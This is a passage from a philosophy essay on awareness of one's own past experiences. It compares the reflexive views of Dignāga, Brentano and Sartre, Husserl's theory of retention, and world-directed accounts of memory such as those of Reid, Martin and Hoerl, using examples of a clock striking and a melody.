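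Kellner also points out that the argument from memory supports self-awareness only for cognitions that people can remember. If a refrigerator hummed all evening and someone in the room can recall nothing of it, the argument gives no reason to think that she was aware of hearing it. It is unclear whether Dignāga thought people could remember all their cognitions. He probably meant to claim that every cognition is aware of itself, because elsewhere in the same work he describes self-awareness without making it depend on later memory.

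### Perceiving and observing

In the preface to *Psychologie vom empirischen Standpunkte* (1874), Brentano declared that experience alone was his teacher. He therefore had to explain how anyone can have experience of his own mind, given Comte's attack on self-observation. He answered by distinguishing inner perception from inner observation.

To observe something is to direct one's attention to it. Brentano agreed with Comte that nobody can observe his own present mental acts. A man who tries to observe his own rage, for example, will find that it has already cooled. But Brentano thought we are still aware of our mental acts while they last, because every act comes with an inner perception of itself. This perception requires no attention, and he believed it could not be mistaken. We can observe an act only afterwards, when memory presents it as past, and memory can be wrong.

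On this account, the reader perceived her hearing of the first three strokes while her attention was on her book. She attends to that hearing only at the fourth stroke, when she has to rely on memory. Brentano can therefore accept that psychologists have to look back at their experiences. He disagrees with the later-state view only about whether they were already aware of those experiences before they looked back.

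One objection is that people can become so absorbed in what they perceive that they are not aware of perceiving it. *Inner Perception Can Never Become Inner Observation* develops a reply from Brentano's own ideas. His distinction between inner perception and inner observation suggests that absorbed people still perceive their perceiving inwardly but do not observe it. This reply makes the view hard to test. If someone absorbed in reading says that she had no idea she was hearing a clock, Brentano can always answer that she means she was not attending to it.

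### One act with two objects

In an 1867 book on Aristotle, Brentano explained inner awareness by an inner sense. By 1874 he held that hearing a sound and being aware of hearing it are a single mental act with two objects. Textor's *Brentano on Consciousness* traces this development, and Thomasson's *After Brentano* sets out the later theory in detail. The *primary* object is the sound, which the hearer attends to. The *secondary* object is the hearing itself, which she apprehends only "incidentally and as something additional". We can separate awareness of the sound from awareness of the hearing only in thought.

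Brentano thought that someone could conceivably hear a sound without being aware of hearing it, but that it would be contradictory for her to be aware of hearing it without the sound being present to her mind. The secondary awareness therefore depends on the primary one, although they occur at the same time. His account gives him an answer to Saṃghabhadra, who argued that a cognition cannot know itself because it cannot be among its own causes. On Brentano's view, the awareness is an aspect of the act, not an effect of it, so it no more needs a cause of its own than a ball's roundness does.

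Brentano also reached the theory through a regress, but a different one from Dignāga's. If an act is conscious only because a second act is directed at it, and the second must be conscious as well, a person who hears one sound must have infinitely many acts *at the same time*. Some philosophers had concluded that the series must end in an unconscious act. Brentano replied that this is unnecessary if the first act is already aware of itself. As Thomasson presents it, this reply shows only that the regress is no reason to believe in unconscious acts, not that they are impossible. A philosopher who has other reasons to believe in them can still use one to end the series.

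A possible objection is that the regress returns inside the act. If the hearing presents itself, and doing so is part of what it is, then it must also present its presenting of itself, and so on. But things can refer to themselves without this difficulty. The sentence "This sentence is in English" is about the whole of itself, and it is complete without an endless series of further sentences.

The comparison gives less support to Brentano's claim that inner perception is infallible. He argued that if the awareness were a separate act caused by the first, we could never be certain it was accurate, whereas an awareness that belongs to the act itself leaves no gap in which an error could arise. Yet the sentence "This sentence has four words" is about itself and is still false. Thomasson defends a more limited claim, that we may have infallible awareness of what our experiences are like from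 the inside. We could still be wrong about anything that depends on their causes and effects, such as whether a feeling is really a belief. Even this limited claim needs more support than the unity of the act provides.

Brentano also held that there are no unconscious mental states, but Thomasson shows that his account of consciousness does not depend on this. He allowed that a hearing without secondary awareness was conceivable, so his followers can say that some mental states, such as those of sleepwalkers, actually lack it. This makes the reflexive view more plausible, but we cannot tell from the theory whether the reader in the clock example heard the first three strokes consciously. She may have heard them unconsciously and still been able to count them.

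### Counting cigarettes

Jean-Paul Sartre agreed with Brentano that every conscious experience involves awareness of itself, but denied that this awareness makes the experience an object. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), he describes counting the cigarettes in his case and finding that there are twelve. While he counts, he attends to the cigarettes, and it seems to him a fact about them that there are twelve. He need not be thinking about himself or his counting, yet if someone asks what he is doing, he answers at once that he is counting.

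Sartre took this to show that he had been aware of his counting all along. He called this awareness *pre-reflective* because he had it before he reflected on what he was doing, and he thought it made reflection possible. He noted that his answer covers the counting he has already done as well as what he is doing when asked. He also argued that he could not have counted without this awareness, since someone who reaches the seventh cigarette must in some way be keeping track of what he is doing. He put the "of" in "consciousness (of) self" in brackets to avoid suggesting that the counting is an object of this awareness.

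Sartre also had a regress argument. If being aware of oneself meant knowing oneself as an object, there would be a knower and a thing known, and the knower would need a further knower in turn. The series would either go on forever or stop at a knower that was unaware of itself. Sartre dismissed the second possibility as absurd because it would mean that a consciousness was unconscious. But his opponents can reply that he confuses a consciousness that is unaware of itself with one that is aware of nothing. They claim only that someone can be conscious of cigarettes without being conscious of that consciousness, which may be false but is not a contradiction.

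The cigarette case is stronger evidence than the regress, but it has another explanation. Ryle would attribute Sartre's quick answer to readiness, as he did with the man working through an argument, rather than to an awareness that accompanied the counting. Sartre may also know that he is counting because he set out to count. The reader's case would be a better test because she did not set out to hear the clock, and she is surprised to find that she has been hearing it.

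### Whether self-awareness is about the experience

Brentano and Sartre agree that the man counting cigarettes is not attending to his counting, and that no second act is directed at it. But Brentano holds that the counting is *about* itself as well as about the cigarettes, which Sartre denies.

Antonelli (2021), in *Consciousness and Intentionality in Franz Brentano*, argues against the increasingly common reading of Brentano on which a conscious state is aware of itself as an object. In Antonelli's view, this reading overlooks both how elusive Brentano thought inner perception was and his concept of an object, which goes back to ancient and medieval philosophy. A similar division exists among Buddhists. Kellner reports that Paul Williams distinguishes two kinds of self-awareness. In the first, which Williams traces to Dignāga, the subjective side of a mental state is aware of its objective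 side. The second, found in the eighth-century philosopher Śāntarakṣita, is a mere "luminosity" that makes a mind, unlike a chariot, conscious, but is not directed at anything.

Sartre's version does not have to explain how an act can be its own object. But if the man's earlier awareness was not about his counting, it is hard to see how it enabled him to answer that he was *counting* the cigarettes rather than sorting or admiring them. Brentano can say that the act presented itself as an act of counting, so the man only had to report what he already perceived.

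Finnigan's survey of contemporary defenders suggests a solution for Sartre. Some of them hold that seeing, desiring and remembering each have a distinctive feel, so that a person who sees something is aware that she is seeing it. Perhaps counting also feels different from sorting without representing the difference, and the man supplies the word "counting" only when he reflects. This would be enough for Sartre, but it would also mean that evidence could refute the view. As Finnigan says, one ordinary conscious experience without the supposed element would do so. Matt MacKenzie argues this way against the claim that every experience comes with a sense of being one's own, citing a study of a person who reported having no such sense.

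Finnigan also describes a much weaker version, on which an experience is self-aware only in being aware of its own content, such as the blue of the cloth. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it doesn't support Dignāga's argument from memory. Awareness of blue would explain why a man later remembers blue, but not why he remembers *seeing* it. For the argument to work, the original experience must have included some awareness of what kind of experience it was, whether he represented this or merely felt it.

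In an earlier essay, *The Transcendence of the Ego*, Sartre describes looking back on a time when he was absorbed in a novel. He tries to recall the lines he was reading and his attitude as he read. He believes that this also revives the consciousness he had of them, without making it an object, and he reports that there was no "I" in it, only the book and its heroes. This seems truer to being lost in a book than Ryle's claim that he always recalls himself doing something. But Sartre's memory would also contain the story and no reader if he had recalled only the story, and not his consciousness of it.

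## The view that present consciousness still holds its own past phases

Even if the reader's hearing of the first stroke was aware of itself, that awareness ended when the hearing did, so three strokes later she would still need a way to get back to it. Edmund Husserl, who had attended Brentano's lectures in Vienna, thought that consciousness at any moment includes a consciousness of what it was just before, so she would not need a way back.

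Husserl developed this idea in a course he gave at Göttingen in the winter of 1904–5 and in notes he wrote over the following years. His *Vorlesungen zur Phänomenologie des inneren Zeitbewußtseins* (1928), lectures on the consciousness of time, combines the course with some of the notes. The book is confusing because it contains both his first model and parts of the model he later replaced it with.

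### Hearing a melody

Husserl's usual example is a melody. Suppose a pianist plays C, D and E. When E sounds, the other two notes are over. A listener who was conscious only of the note now sounding would hear C, then D, then E, but she would never hear one note follow another. As Zahavi explains in *Inner Time-Consciousness and Pre-reflective Self-awareness*, Husserl thought that nobody could perceive succession if consciousness were a series of unconnected points, like a string of pearls. Yet the listener cannot go on hearing C and D as before, since she would then hear a chord. While she hears E, she has to be conscious of C and D as notes that are over.

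Husserl asks how anything can appear to last, or to follow something else, and sets aside whether the intervals we experience match those a clock would measure. He also distinguishes the time of an experience from the time of its object. If we look at a piece of chalk, close our eyes and open them again, we have two perceptions with a gap between them, but we see a single piece of chalk that has been there throughout.

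His solution is that every moment of hearing is a single experience with three aspects. The *primal impression* is consciousness of the part of the melody that is sounding now. *Retention* is consciousness of the part that has just passed, and *protention* is a more or less vague anticipation of the part about to come. If the pianist stops after D, protention makes the silence sound like an interruption. According to Zahavi, a primal impression never occurs alone, and we can separate it from the other two only in theory.

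In *Husserl et les limites du modèle intentionnaliste de la conscience*, Gyemant points out that a retention is not itself past. When E sounds, the listener's retention of D exists at the same moment as her primal impression of E, and only D is over.

Husserl first called retention "fresh memory" and "primary memory", as Rodemeyer notes in *Husserl's development of retention*. The second is also James's term. Both names are a little misleading, because Husserl came to distinguish retention sharply from *recollection*, or remembering in the ordinary sense. Retention is part of hearing a melody and happens without effort. The listener does not stop hearing the melody at each new note to recollect the last one, as Mudri (2021) points out in *The constitutive function of intentionality in Husserl's phenomenology*.

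Recollection and retention also differ in structure. Recollection is an act that takes time. If the listener runs through the melody in her head that evening, she reproduces an earlier hearing that had its own "now", retentions and protentions. A retention does not unfold over time. Gyemant explains that if it did, it would need retentions of its own to hold it together, and those would need others. Husserl therefore treats retentions as phases of an act rather than as acts.

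A retention differs from an echo, as Gomes (2024) observes in *A estruturação da unidade do fluxo de consciência no tempo*. A listener hears an echo now, even if it is faint, so if an echo of the note C overlapped with the note E, she would hear two notes together. An after-image, the patch of colour that people see after looking at a bright lamp, also appears as present, though something earlier may have caused it. Echoes and after-images themselves last for a while, so a person needs retention even to notice them fading.

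### Three notes at three moments

To set out what the listener is conscious of at each moment, let P(C) stand for her primal impression of C, and R[…] for a retention of whatever is inside the brackets. The notation extends one Zahavi uses. It leaves out protentions and treats each note as instantaneous.

| Moment | Note sounding | What her consciousness contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | P(C) |
| 2 | D | P(D) + R[P(C)] |
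| 3 | E | P(E) + R[P(D) + R[P(C)]] |

At the first moment, the listener hears C. At the second, she hears D and retains her hearing of C. At the third, she hears E and retains the *whole* of her consciousness at the second moment, which included both her hearing of D and her retention of C. At every later moment, she likewise has a new primal impression and retains everything her consciousness contained the moment before.

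The nesting explains why she does not hear a chord, since only E's primal impression is outside a retention. It also explains why she hears the notes in the right order, since C is inside two sets of brackets and D is inside one. If the pianist had played D, C, E instead, the third line would have been P(E) + R[P(C) + R[P(D)]]. A plain list of retained notes would be the same for both melodies, so it would need something more to show which note came first.

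Real notes last, so the listener already retains the beginning of C while C is still sounding, and the change that the table shows in steps is continuous. Mudri describes the retained parts as sinking one beneath another and fading, but never quite disappearing.

The reader's case has the same form with one more step. At the fourth stroke she has a primal impression of that stroke, and the three earlier strokes are one, two and three retentions deep. Because the strokes sounded alike, their depth is almost the only thing that distinguishes them. If this nested structure is still intact after six seconds, it contains the right answer, "three", but she may not be able to get the answer from it. Bergson had to rebuild the strokes in imagination, which would be unnecessary if people could count their retentions.

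### Across to the notes and along the flow

Everything inside the brackets in the table is a *hearing*, so the listener retains P(C), not just C. Husserl builds on this in section 39 of the lectures, where he says that retention has a double intentionality. In what he calls the transverse direction, the listener's retentions make her conscious of the notes, and so of a melody that has lasted for some time. In the longitudinal direction, they make her conscious of the earlier phases of her own hearing as they run on into the present one.

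Gyemant stresses that a single series of retentions holds both the notes and the hearings of them. In the third line of the table, the letters C, D and E show the melody, and the nesting of the brackets shows the course of the hearing. A listener can attend to either the melody or the hearing. According to Gomes, Husserl describes one way of looking that dwells on the tone as it continues, and another that follows the passing consciousness of the tone from beginning to end.

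This is why, on the retention view, the reader at the fourth stroke can attend either to the earlier strokes or to her hearing of them.

But the argument from the melody supports only the first direction. If the listener retained the notes but not her hearings of them, the third line would read P(E) + R[D + R[C]], and she would still hear three notes in order rather than a chord. Husserl needs more than the fact that people hear melodies to show that she also retains her hearings.

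In section 39, Husserl says that when a stretch of consciousness is over, we can look back at it and find that it formed a unity, and he asks how we could be conscious of this unity. He answers that the flow of consciousness constitutes its own unity while constituting the unity of the tone, and admits that this sounds scandalous and perhaps absurd. ("Constitute" here means to bring to appearance, not to manufacture.) A defender of the world-directed view will reply that when we look back, we find the unity of the *melody* and attribute it to our hearing. Husserl's description is plausible, particularly for someone who was listening closely, but it is a description rather than an argument, so an opponent who reports finding only the melody has not made a mistake in reasoning.

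### The model Husserl gave up

Husserl had earlier tried to explain the consciousness of time with a general theory of perception, in which perceiving something involves a sensation and an interpretation of it. When a person sees a red ball, her experience contains a sensed red, which is not yet a property of anything, and she interprets it as the colour of the ball. Mudri compares the sensations to the inputs of a mathematical function and the interpretation to the formula, without which the inputs would yield nothing.

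This idea extends naturally to time. When E sounds, the listener's experience still contains content from C and D. She interprets the content for E as a note sounding now and the content from C and D as past notes. So she could interpret the same content first as a present note and later as a past one.

The difficulty is that all three tone-contents exist now. If having a tone-content is what makes the listener hear a note, she should hear a chord and merely *believe* that two of its notes are old. Interpreting the contents as past doesn't help much, because the interpretation also happens now, and it is not clear how combining two present things could make her conscious of a third that is gone. A person can take a faded photograph as a picture of the past only because they already know what it is for something to be past.

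Husserl had seen this problem in Brentano's analysis of time, which was known mainly from Brentano's teaching. Brentano held that every perception immediately gives rise to further presentations of what we have just perceived. Husserl begins his lectures by examining this theory of "original associations", and one of his objections is that these presentations would themselves be present. But the interpretation model has the same fault, and de Warren (2010) says in *The retention of time past* that the difficulties in Brentano's account resurfaced in Husserl's.

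A second difficulty is that the listener's interpreting lasts as long as the melody. Mudri says that the model became unsatisfactory when Husserl realised that acts of consciousness, and not only their objects, are spread out in time. If the listener can be conscious of anything lasting only by interpreting some content, then she can be conscious of her own interpreting only through a further interpretation, and a regress begins.

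Husserl therefore gave up the idea that a retention consists of a present content and an interpretation. When E sounds, the listener's experience no longer contains any C-content, only a consciousness of C as just past. The published lectures still contain much of the older language, but Husserl remarks in a footnote to the first section that not all constitution follows the pattern of content and interpretation. Some scholars think he could have kept part of this pattern. *Der absolute Fluss und die temporale Auffassung* (2022), for example, describes retentions and protentions as a "temporal apprehension" that belongs to the flow of consciousness itself.

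### Acts and the flow

In a text from around 1909, Husserl distinguished three levels. The first consists of things in ordinary time, such as the clock and its strokes. The second consists of acts, such as the reader's hearing of a stroke, which begins, lasts for a while and ends in the time of her own conscious life. The third is what he called the absolute flow, the continual passage of primal impressions into retentions. She is conscious of her acts through this flow.

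Philosophers disagree about how the second and third levels are related. John Brough and Robert Sokolowski take Husserl literally and hold that the flow is distinct from the acts it makes us conscious of. On this interpretation, the reader's three hearings are three short-lived unities, and the flow is her continuous experiencing of them. The flow also makes her conscious of the flow itself.

Zahavi argues that this reading brings back the model Husserl was trying to escape, in which one thing in the mind becomes conscious because another is directed at it. He asks whether the flow is aware of itself. If it is not, we have no explanation of why its relation to an act should amount to *self*-awareness. If it is aware of itself through something else, there is a regress. If it is aware of itself directly, the act could equally have been aware of itself from the start, and the extra level is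 unnecessary. He adds that the reading multiplies kinds of awareness. A person who reflects on her perception of a penknife would be conscious of the penknife, her perception, her act of reflecting and the flow, and he finds it hard to see how the last two differ.

On his own reading, the flow is nothing but the acts' awareness of themselves. Before anyone reflects, there is only the world and a stream of experiencing. Separate acts with a beginning and an end appear when a person reflects on the stream or recollects it. He grants that distinguishing the acts from the experiencing of them is still useful, because seeing a bird, hearing a melody and smelling a rose are different acts, but we are aware of them all in the same way. However, he does not think the acts and the experiencing are separable. He also concedes that Husserl never became entirely clear about this and that the texts support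 more than one interpretation.

In his reply, *The Most Difficult of all Phenomenological Problems*, Brough (2010) denies that he and Sokolowski ever treated the flow as separate from the acts, or the acts as fully fledged objects. He thinks the flow and the acts are distinct but inseparable aspects of one consciousness. He has a good scholarly case, since Husserl drew the distinction around 1909, called it a "radical demarcation" in 1917–18, and was still drawing it in manuscripts of the early 1930s.

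Brough also has an argument that does not depend on the texts. He might be leafing through a magazine with music on the radio while he remembers the sound of popcorn popping in the kitchen. Without reflecting, he is aware that these are different activities and that one may end while the others go on. If consciousness were not already divided in this way, any divisions that reflection made would be arbitrary.

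This seems right about experiences as different as remembering and listening. It is less obvious for the reader, whose three hearings were of the same kind and passed unnoticed. If Brough is right, her three hearings were already distinct and ordered before she looked back, and reflection only finds them. On Zahavi's reading, she lived through one continuous stretch of hearing and divides it into three when she reflects. Bergson reports that he first remembered the strokes as a single phrase, which fits Zahavi's reading slightly better. But he was describing the remembered strokes, not his hearing of them, and he could have heard each stroke separately and still remembered them as a phrase.

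### Whether this is still intentionality

Brough and Zahavi agree that the reader is not conscious of her earlier hearing in the way she is conscious of the clock. They disagree about whether her consciousness of the hearing is intentional at all. In his *Logical Investigations*, Husserl had defined intentionality as the directedness of an act to an object. The awareness along the flow doesn't fit this definition, because Husserl denies that the retained phases are its objects.

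Zahavi concludes that Husserl's term "longitudinal intentionality" is misleading. He thinks the awareness cannot be a relation, because any relation, even of an experience to itself, would divide the experience into something that is aware and something it is aware of, and this division causes the regress. Brough prefers to distinguish two kinds of intentionality, only one of which makes an object of what it is directed at. This would explain why Husserl sometimes calls retention intentional and sometimes denies that it is.

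Gyemant agrees that we can call the awareness intentional only if we change the concept, but she argues that "intentional" no longer tells us much if it comes to cover whatever belongs to the stream of consciousness. She considers an idea from Husserl's writings on language, that of a *tendency*. When we read a word, we see the printed shape but pass straight through it to the meaning. Each retention might similarly pass over into the next without aiming at anything. But she finds a flaw in this suggestion. A reader can always stop and look at the printed shape as an object in its own right, so a tendency can turn into ordinary intentionality, whereas the two directions of retention cannot turn into each other.

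Brough's position seems the best of these for past phases. Zahavi's claim that no relation is involved makes sense for an experience that is aware of itself while it occurs. But when E sounds, the listener's hearing of C is over and her retention of that hearing is not, so the two are different, and the retention is a consciousness of the hearing. Husserl says in section 39 that the constituting phases cannot be identical with the phases they constitute. If intentionality is just being about something, a retention of an earlier hearing has it, even though the listener does not single that hearing out.

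The choice affects what retention can contribute to retrospective awareness. If retention is about the earlier hearing, the reader is already aware of her past experience and only needs to attend to it. Otherwise, she has no awareness directed at that experience until she reflects, and retention only supplies the material for her reflection.

### A second flow

Husserl's account seems to lead to a regress of its own. The listener hears a melody that lasts three seconds, and her hearing of it also lasts three seconds. If she needs a flow of consciousness to be aware that the melody lasts, she seems to need a second flow to be aware that her hearing lasts, then a third, and so on.

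Husserl replied that "the self-appearance of the flow does not require a second flow". The table shows why this is reasonable. The brackets in the third line already contain her hearing of C and her hearing of D, so she does not need a second flow to be conscious of them.

However, the latest phase, P(E), is not inside any brackets. It is her hearing of E, and she will not retain it until the next moment. If retention is the only way consciousness appears to itself, then every phase is unconscious when it occurs and becomes conscious only afterwards. Manfred Frank, Michel Henry and Jacques Derrida each made a version of this criticism. Gyemant calls the present phase a blind spot and compares it to the patch of ground under our feet.

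In a text from late 1911, Husserl wondered whether there might be an "ultimate consciousness" that made the current phase conscious and was itself necessarily unconscious. Nearly all of this text became section 39, but the paragraph about ultimate consciousness does not appear there. In another passage, which Zahavi quotes, Husserl rejects the idea: "Consciousness is necessarily consciousness in each of its phases." He argues that if we were conscious of the first phase of an experience only by retaining it, we could not explain why it has the character of being *now*. He also calls it nonsense to suppose that an unconscious content could become conscious later, because if nothing appeared, there would be nothing to retain.

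The first reason depends on confusing the note with the hearing of it. The listener hears E as sounding now, and P(E) accounts for this, but it does not follow that she is also aware of P(E).

The second is close to Dignāga's premise that nobody can remember what she was not aware of, and it has the same weakness. Saṃghabhadra would say that only the note appeared, not the hearing, and that a later state can still be directed at the hearing. The melody example does not rule this out. A defender of the later-state view could therefore accept every line of the table and maintain that the listener first becomes aware of hearing C at the second moment, when she retains that hearing.

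So Husserl needs the reflexive view for the latest phase of every experience. He adds an account of what happens to that awareness next. When P(C) becomes R[P(C)], the listener keeps, in a modified form, the awareness that belonged to her hearing. As Zahavi puts it, the tone then appears to her both as having just been and as having just been experienced.

### Whether "retaining" explains anything

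A sceptic might say that when Husserl explains our consciousness of notes that have just passed by saying that we retain them, he only names the fact he set out to explain. The sceptic can also ask what makes a retained note appear past. Gyemant points out that a retention has the same object as the primal impression it came from, in every respect except the temporal one, and that the pastness cannot come from the retention, which is present. With the interpretation model, Husserl at least tried to explain this. After he abandoned that model, he no longer offered any mechanism.

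Konrad Cramer made a related criticism of Husserl's view that the stream of consciousness is aware of itself. If we ask what appears when the stream appears to itself, Cramer says, the only answer is "a stream that appears to itself", which is circular. Zahavi accepts that nobody can define self-awareness in terms of anything simpler. He thinks this is a problem only for theories that try to define it that way, and Husserl's did not.

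This is a fair reply, since every theory takes something as basic. But if consciousness of something as just past is basic, Husserl cannot also claim to have explained how a present state is directed at something that is gone.

Husserl has explained less than that. If we take it as given that people can be conscious of what has just passed, the nesting explains the order in which they hear notes and the difference between a melody and a chord. It also implies that whoever is still conscious of a note in this way is still conscious of hearing it, which does not follow from that fact alone. Other philosophers do without retention and explain the hearing of melodies by supposing that a single experience spans the whole interval. If they are right, the implication does not hold, and Husserl's argument that we *must* retain our past phases loses its main support.

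### Reflecting on what is slipping away

Husserl distinguishes being conscious of an experience from knowing about it. The reader was conscious of her hearing throughout, but she has to reflect to know that she had been hearing a clock. By the time she does, the first strokes are over, and even the hearing that prompted her to reflect has begun to pass.

Retention makes this less of a problem than it was for the later-state view. According to Zahavi, Husserl held that reflection begins by grasping the phase that prompted it, which has just elapsed. It can do so because the person still retains that phase. When the reader asks herself at the fourth stroke what she has been hearing, her hearing is still part of what she is conscious of, so she can reflect on it by shifting her attention. This is why her earlier hearing seems to her to have been going on before she turned to it.

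Husserl agrees with James and Saṃghabhadra that the first phase of an experience can become an *object* only after it has elapsed. He also agrees that the act of reflecting is not its own object and can become one only through a further reflection. But he denies that the reader's hearing was unknown to her in every sense until she reflected on it.

Zahavi argues for this view by noting that, when the reader reflects, she is aware of an earlier hearing as *hers*. If she had not been acquainted with it at all before, she would have to recognise it as belonging to the same person as her present thought, and it is unclear what she could recognise it by. Armstrong accepts that this recognition is a further step, as in the case of Mrs Gradgrind. On the retention view, the reader does not need that step, because the earlier hearing is part of the consciousness from which she reflects. This at least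 explains why a person never retains anyone else's experiences, though it is harder to say whether it explains why the retained experiences feel like her own.

The reader was conscious of the strokes and of her hearing in different ways. The strokes were in the background, like the hum of a refrigerator, and she could have attended to them at any time. Zahavi quotes a passage in which Husserl warns against confusing background sounds, which are objects we do not attend to, with our hearing of them. We live through the hearing, and it is not an object at all, even a faint or unattended one, until we reflect on it.

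Reflection of this kind works only while retention lasts. Because Husserl set measured time aside, his analysis doesn't specify how many seconds that is, and we cannot use it to determine whether the first stroke is still retained when the fourth sounds. When the reader recollects the evening a week later, she can again choose what to attend to. As Gyemant says, someone who remembers seeing a friend yesterday may be interested in the friend or in having seen him.

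## The view that we are aware of past events, not of past experiences

Husserl thought that a person who looks back can attend either to what she heard or to her hearing of it. On the world-directed view, she can attend only to what she heard. At the fourth stroke, the reader can attend to the three earlier strokes, including how loud they were and how far apart, but she will not find three experiences of hearing them as well. Defenders of the view accept that she can still know that she heard the strokes, but deny that she knows this by being aware of her hearing in the way she is aware of the strokes.

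### Looking for the hearing

The main support for the view is an observation that philosophers call *transparency*. According to Hoerl's *Transparency, Time, and Perspective* (2018), when we try to focus on our own perceptual experiences, we end up attending to the objects of those experiences and the objects' properties. Someone who tries to attend to her seeing of a lemon will probably just look harder at the yellow. According to the stronger form of the thesis, set out in *Comments on Christoph Hoerl’s “Experience and Time”* (2018), we manage to attend *only* to the objects and their properties. The world-directed view needs this stronger form, since Husserl could also agree that we attend to the objects.

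In *Experience and Time*, Phillips (2009) uses an example from Peter Strawson, who imagined asking an ordinary person to describe his visual experience. The man replies that he sees the red light of the setting sun through the branches of the elms, and deer grazing on the grass. He answers a question about his experience by describing trees and deer, but it is hard to think of a better answer. Similarly, if someone asks the reader what it was like to hear the first three strokes, she will say that they were deep, rather slow and muffled by the wall.

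An opponent needs to find something remembered about the hearing that is not simply a feature of the strokes. One candidate is its timing, since the hearing began, lasted for a while and ended. Phillips replies that we always judge the timing of our experiences by the timing of their objects. To say how long she heard the first stroke for, the reader would think about how long the stroke lasted. But he does not conclude that the timing of experience is hidden from us. *The Temporal Structure*, another of his essays, calls temporal properties the only ones that experience and its objects manifestly share. An experience of something that lasts also lasts, whereas an experience of yellow is not yellow. Hoerl rejects the suggestion that we are aware of such features of our experiences. On either account, the reader has to attend to the strokes to learn anything about when she heard them.

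Another candidate is the reader's inattention, which was surely a fact about her and not about the clock. But perhaps she remembers only indistinct strokes, and infers that she was not listening because she cannot say whether the second was quieter than the first and is surprised to find that there were three. Jinendrabuddhi's example, that we can remember a past perception as visual and not auditory, has a similar answer. The reader remembers something with a pitch and a loudness, and she knows that we perceive those by hearing.

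This does not prove the strong thesis, because the thesis is based on what people find when they introspect, and Husserl reported finding more. But it seems fair to ask anyone who finds more to name a feature of the hearing that we can't explain in one of these ways.

The view also has to allow for the reader's knowledge that she heard the clock. Michael Tye, quoted in Hoerl's *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself* (2013), says that by introspection he is aware *that* he is having an experience of a red flash followed by a green one, but he is not aware of two "inner particulars", an experience of the red flash and an experience of the green. Similarly, a man who opens the fridge can be aware that the milk has run out without being aware of any milk. So the reader may know that she heard the strokes even if she is not aware of her hearing. In that case, Dignāga would have been wrong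 to infer from such knowledge that she remembers the hearing as well as the sound.

### The past thing itself

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave an early version of the claim that in memory we are directly aware of the past thing. In the modernised edition of his essay on memory from Early Modern Texts, he calls it an obvious truth that memory must have an object, and that everyone can distinguish the thing remembered, which must be past, from the remembering of it, which happens now.

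Reid attacked what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* calls the storehouse model. On this model, things leave impressions on the brain, the impressions have counterparts in the mind, and these counterparts are what we are aware of when we perceive, remember or imagine. A person who remembers a clock striking would therefore be aware of a present, picture-like remnant. Reid held that something present cannot be what she remembers. The model also leaves no real difference between remembering and imagining, since both consist in having such a picture.

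This is a good argument against the view that we remember stored copies, but not against the view that we remember past experiences, because the reader's hearing of the first stroke is as much in the past as the stroke itself. Reid also held that a sensation has no object other than the feeling itself, so someone who remembers a pain presumably remembers a feeling. A world-directed theorist can take from Reid the idea that memory is directly of the past thing, but has to argue separately that the past thing is never an experience.

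M. G. F. Martin's *Out of the past* (2001) offers a more recent version, on which episodic recall is retained acquaintance. In *Consciousness, Time, and Memory* (2018), Phillips explains and accepts the underlying idea that every form of memory preserves some past psychological success. Recollection preserves an ability that came with a person's earlier apprehension of a thing. The reader heard those particular strokes and can still bring them to mind. If her husband had merely told her that the clock struck three times, she would know the same fact but would lack this ability.

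On this account, her earlier hearing explains why she can remember the strokes, but it need not be what she remembers. Similarly, years of lessons explain why someone can read French, but the lessons are not what they read about. Martin's wording is less helpful to the world-directed view, because he describes episodic memory as the recall of "an experiential encounter", and an encounter with a clock includes somebody hearing it. A defender of the view has to keep the idea of retained acquaintance but say that we remember only the clock's striking and not the hearing of it.

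We still need to explain what makes the strokes seem *past* to her. Hoerl (2014), in *Remembering events and remembering looks*, suggests an alternative to the natural answer that she remembers having experienced them. He distinguishes remembering seeing a thing, his term for episodic memory, from remembering what it looks like. To imagine the Mona Lisa on the living-room wall, a man must remember what it looks like, but he need not recall any occasion when he saw it. He draws on knowledge about the painting.

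Suppose that he used to live in Paris and often visited the Louvre. He can no longer tell one visit from another, yet he remembers them as past. According to Hoerl, this is because he knows how things have changed since: he moved away, and those visits will not happen again. In other cases people can place an event more exactly, as when someone on the way to work reconstructs what she did between turning off the stove and leaving the house. In both cases, on Hoerl's account, people remember the event as past because they know what has happened since, not because the memory image has a special quality.

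This addition is useful but not enough without Martin's idea. If the reader's husband tells her that the clock has just struck three, she knows the strokes are over, and she may know from long habit what that clock sounds like, so she can imagine three strokes and think of them as past. She still doesn't remember them, because she didn't hear them.

### Hearing one thing after another

Husserl's argument from the melody seemed to show that a listener's present consciousness must include her earlier consciousness. The argument starts from the point that, in William James's words, "a succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession." Phillips illustrates this with a man who hears a robin in the morning and a nightingale in the evening. The man has two experiences in succession, but he does not hear one song follow the other.

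Many philosophers have concluded that he would need to be aware of both songs at once. James quotes Wilhelm Volkmann, who wrote that to represent A and B as occurring in succession, we must represent them simultaneously. Hermann Lotze likewise required a single indivisible act that takes in both. This is now known as the *principle of simultaneous awareness*: to be aware of two things as successive, a person must be aware of both at the same moment.

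Memory is the obvious way to meet this requirement without implying that we hear all the notes of a melody at once. Reid held that when we watch a moving body, we see where it is now and remember its advance to that place. He accepted that, strictly speaking, we therefore never perceive succession.

C. D. Broad's example of a clock face shows what is wrong with Reid's theory. People can see a second hand moving, but they can only see *that* an hour hand has moved. Someone who looks at the hour hand in the evening and remembers that it was near the top of the dial at lunchtime perceives its present position and remembers an earlier one. Reid's theory requires nothing more for seeing movement, yet she does not see the hand move. The usual reply is that seeing movement requires the primary memory, or retention, that James and Husserl had already described, rather than ordinary recollection.

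One can also reject the principle. Hoerl points out that philosophers have used James's slogan for two claims. The first is that a succession of experiences does not always amount to an experience of succession. The second is that an experience of succession never consists of a succession of experiences. The robin and the nightingale support only the first claim, but Volkmann needs the second. *An appearance of succession requires a succession of appearances* similarly distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of the slogan. The strong sense rests on an extra assumption, and anyone who makes that assumption must either deny that experience is as it seems or give an account of temporal experience that does not fit it.

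### An experience as long as the melody

*Extensionalists* hold that an experience of change lasts as long as the change it presents. When a listener hears C, D and E, she has one experience that lasts as long as the three notes, and her hearing of each note is part of it. She hears each note in the same way, while it is sounding. She also hears D follow C, because she hears them in turn within a single experience, so she doesn't need to be in a state at any moment that is directed at something earlier.

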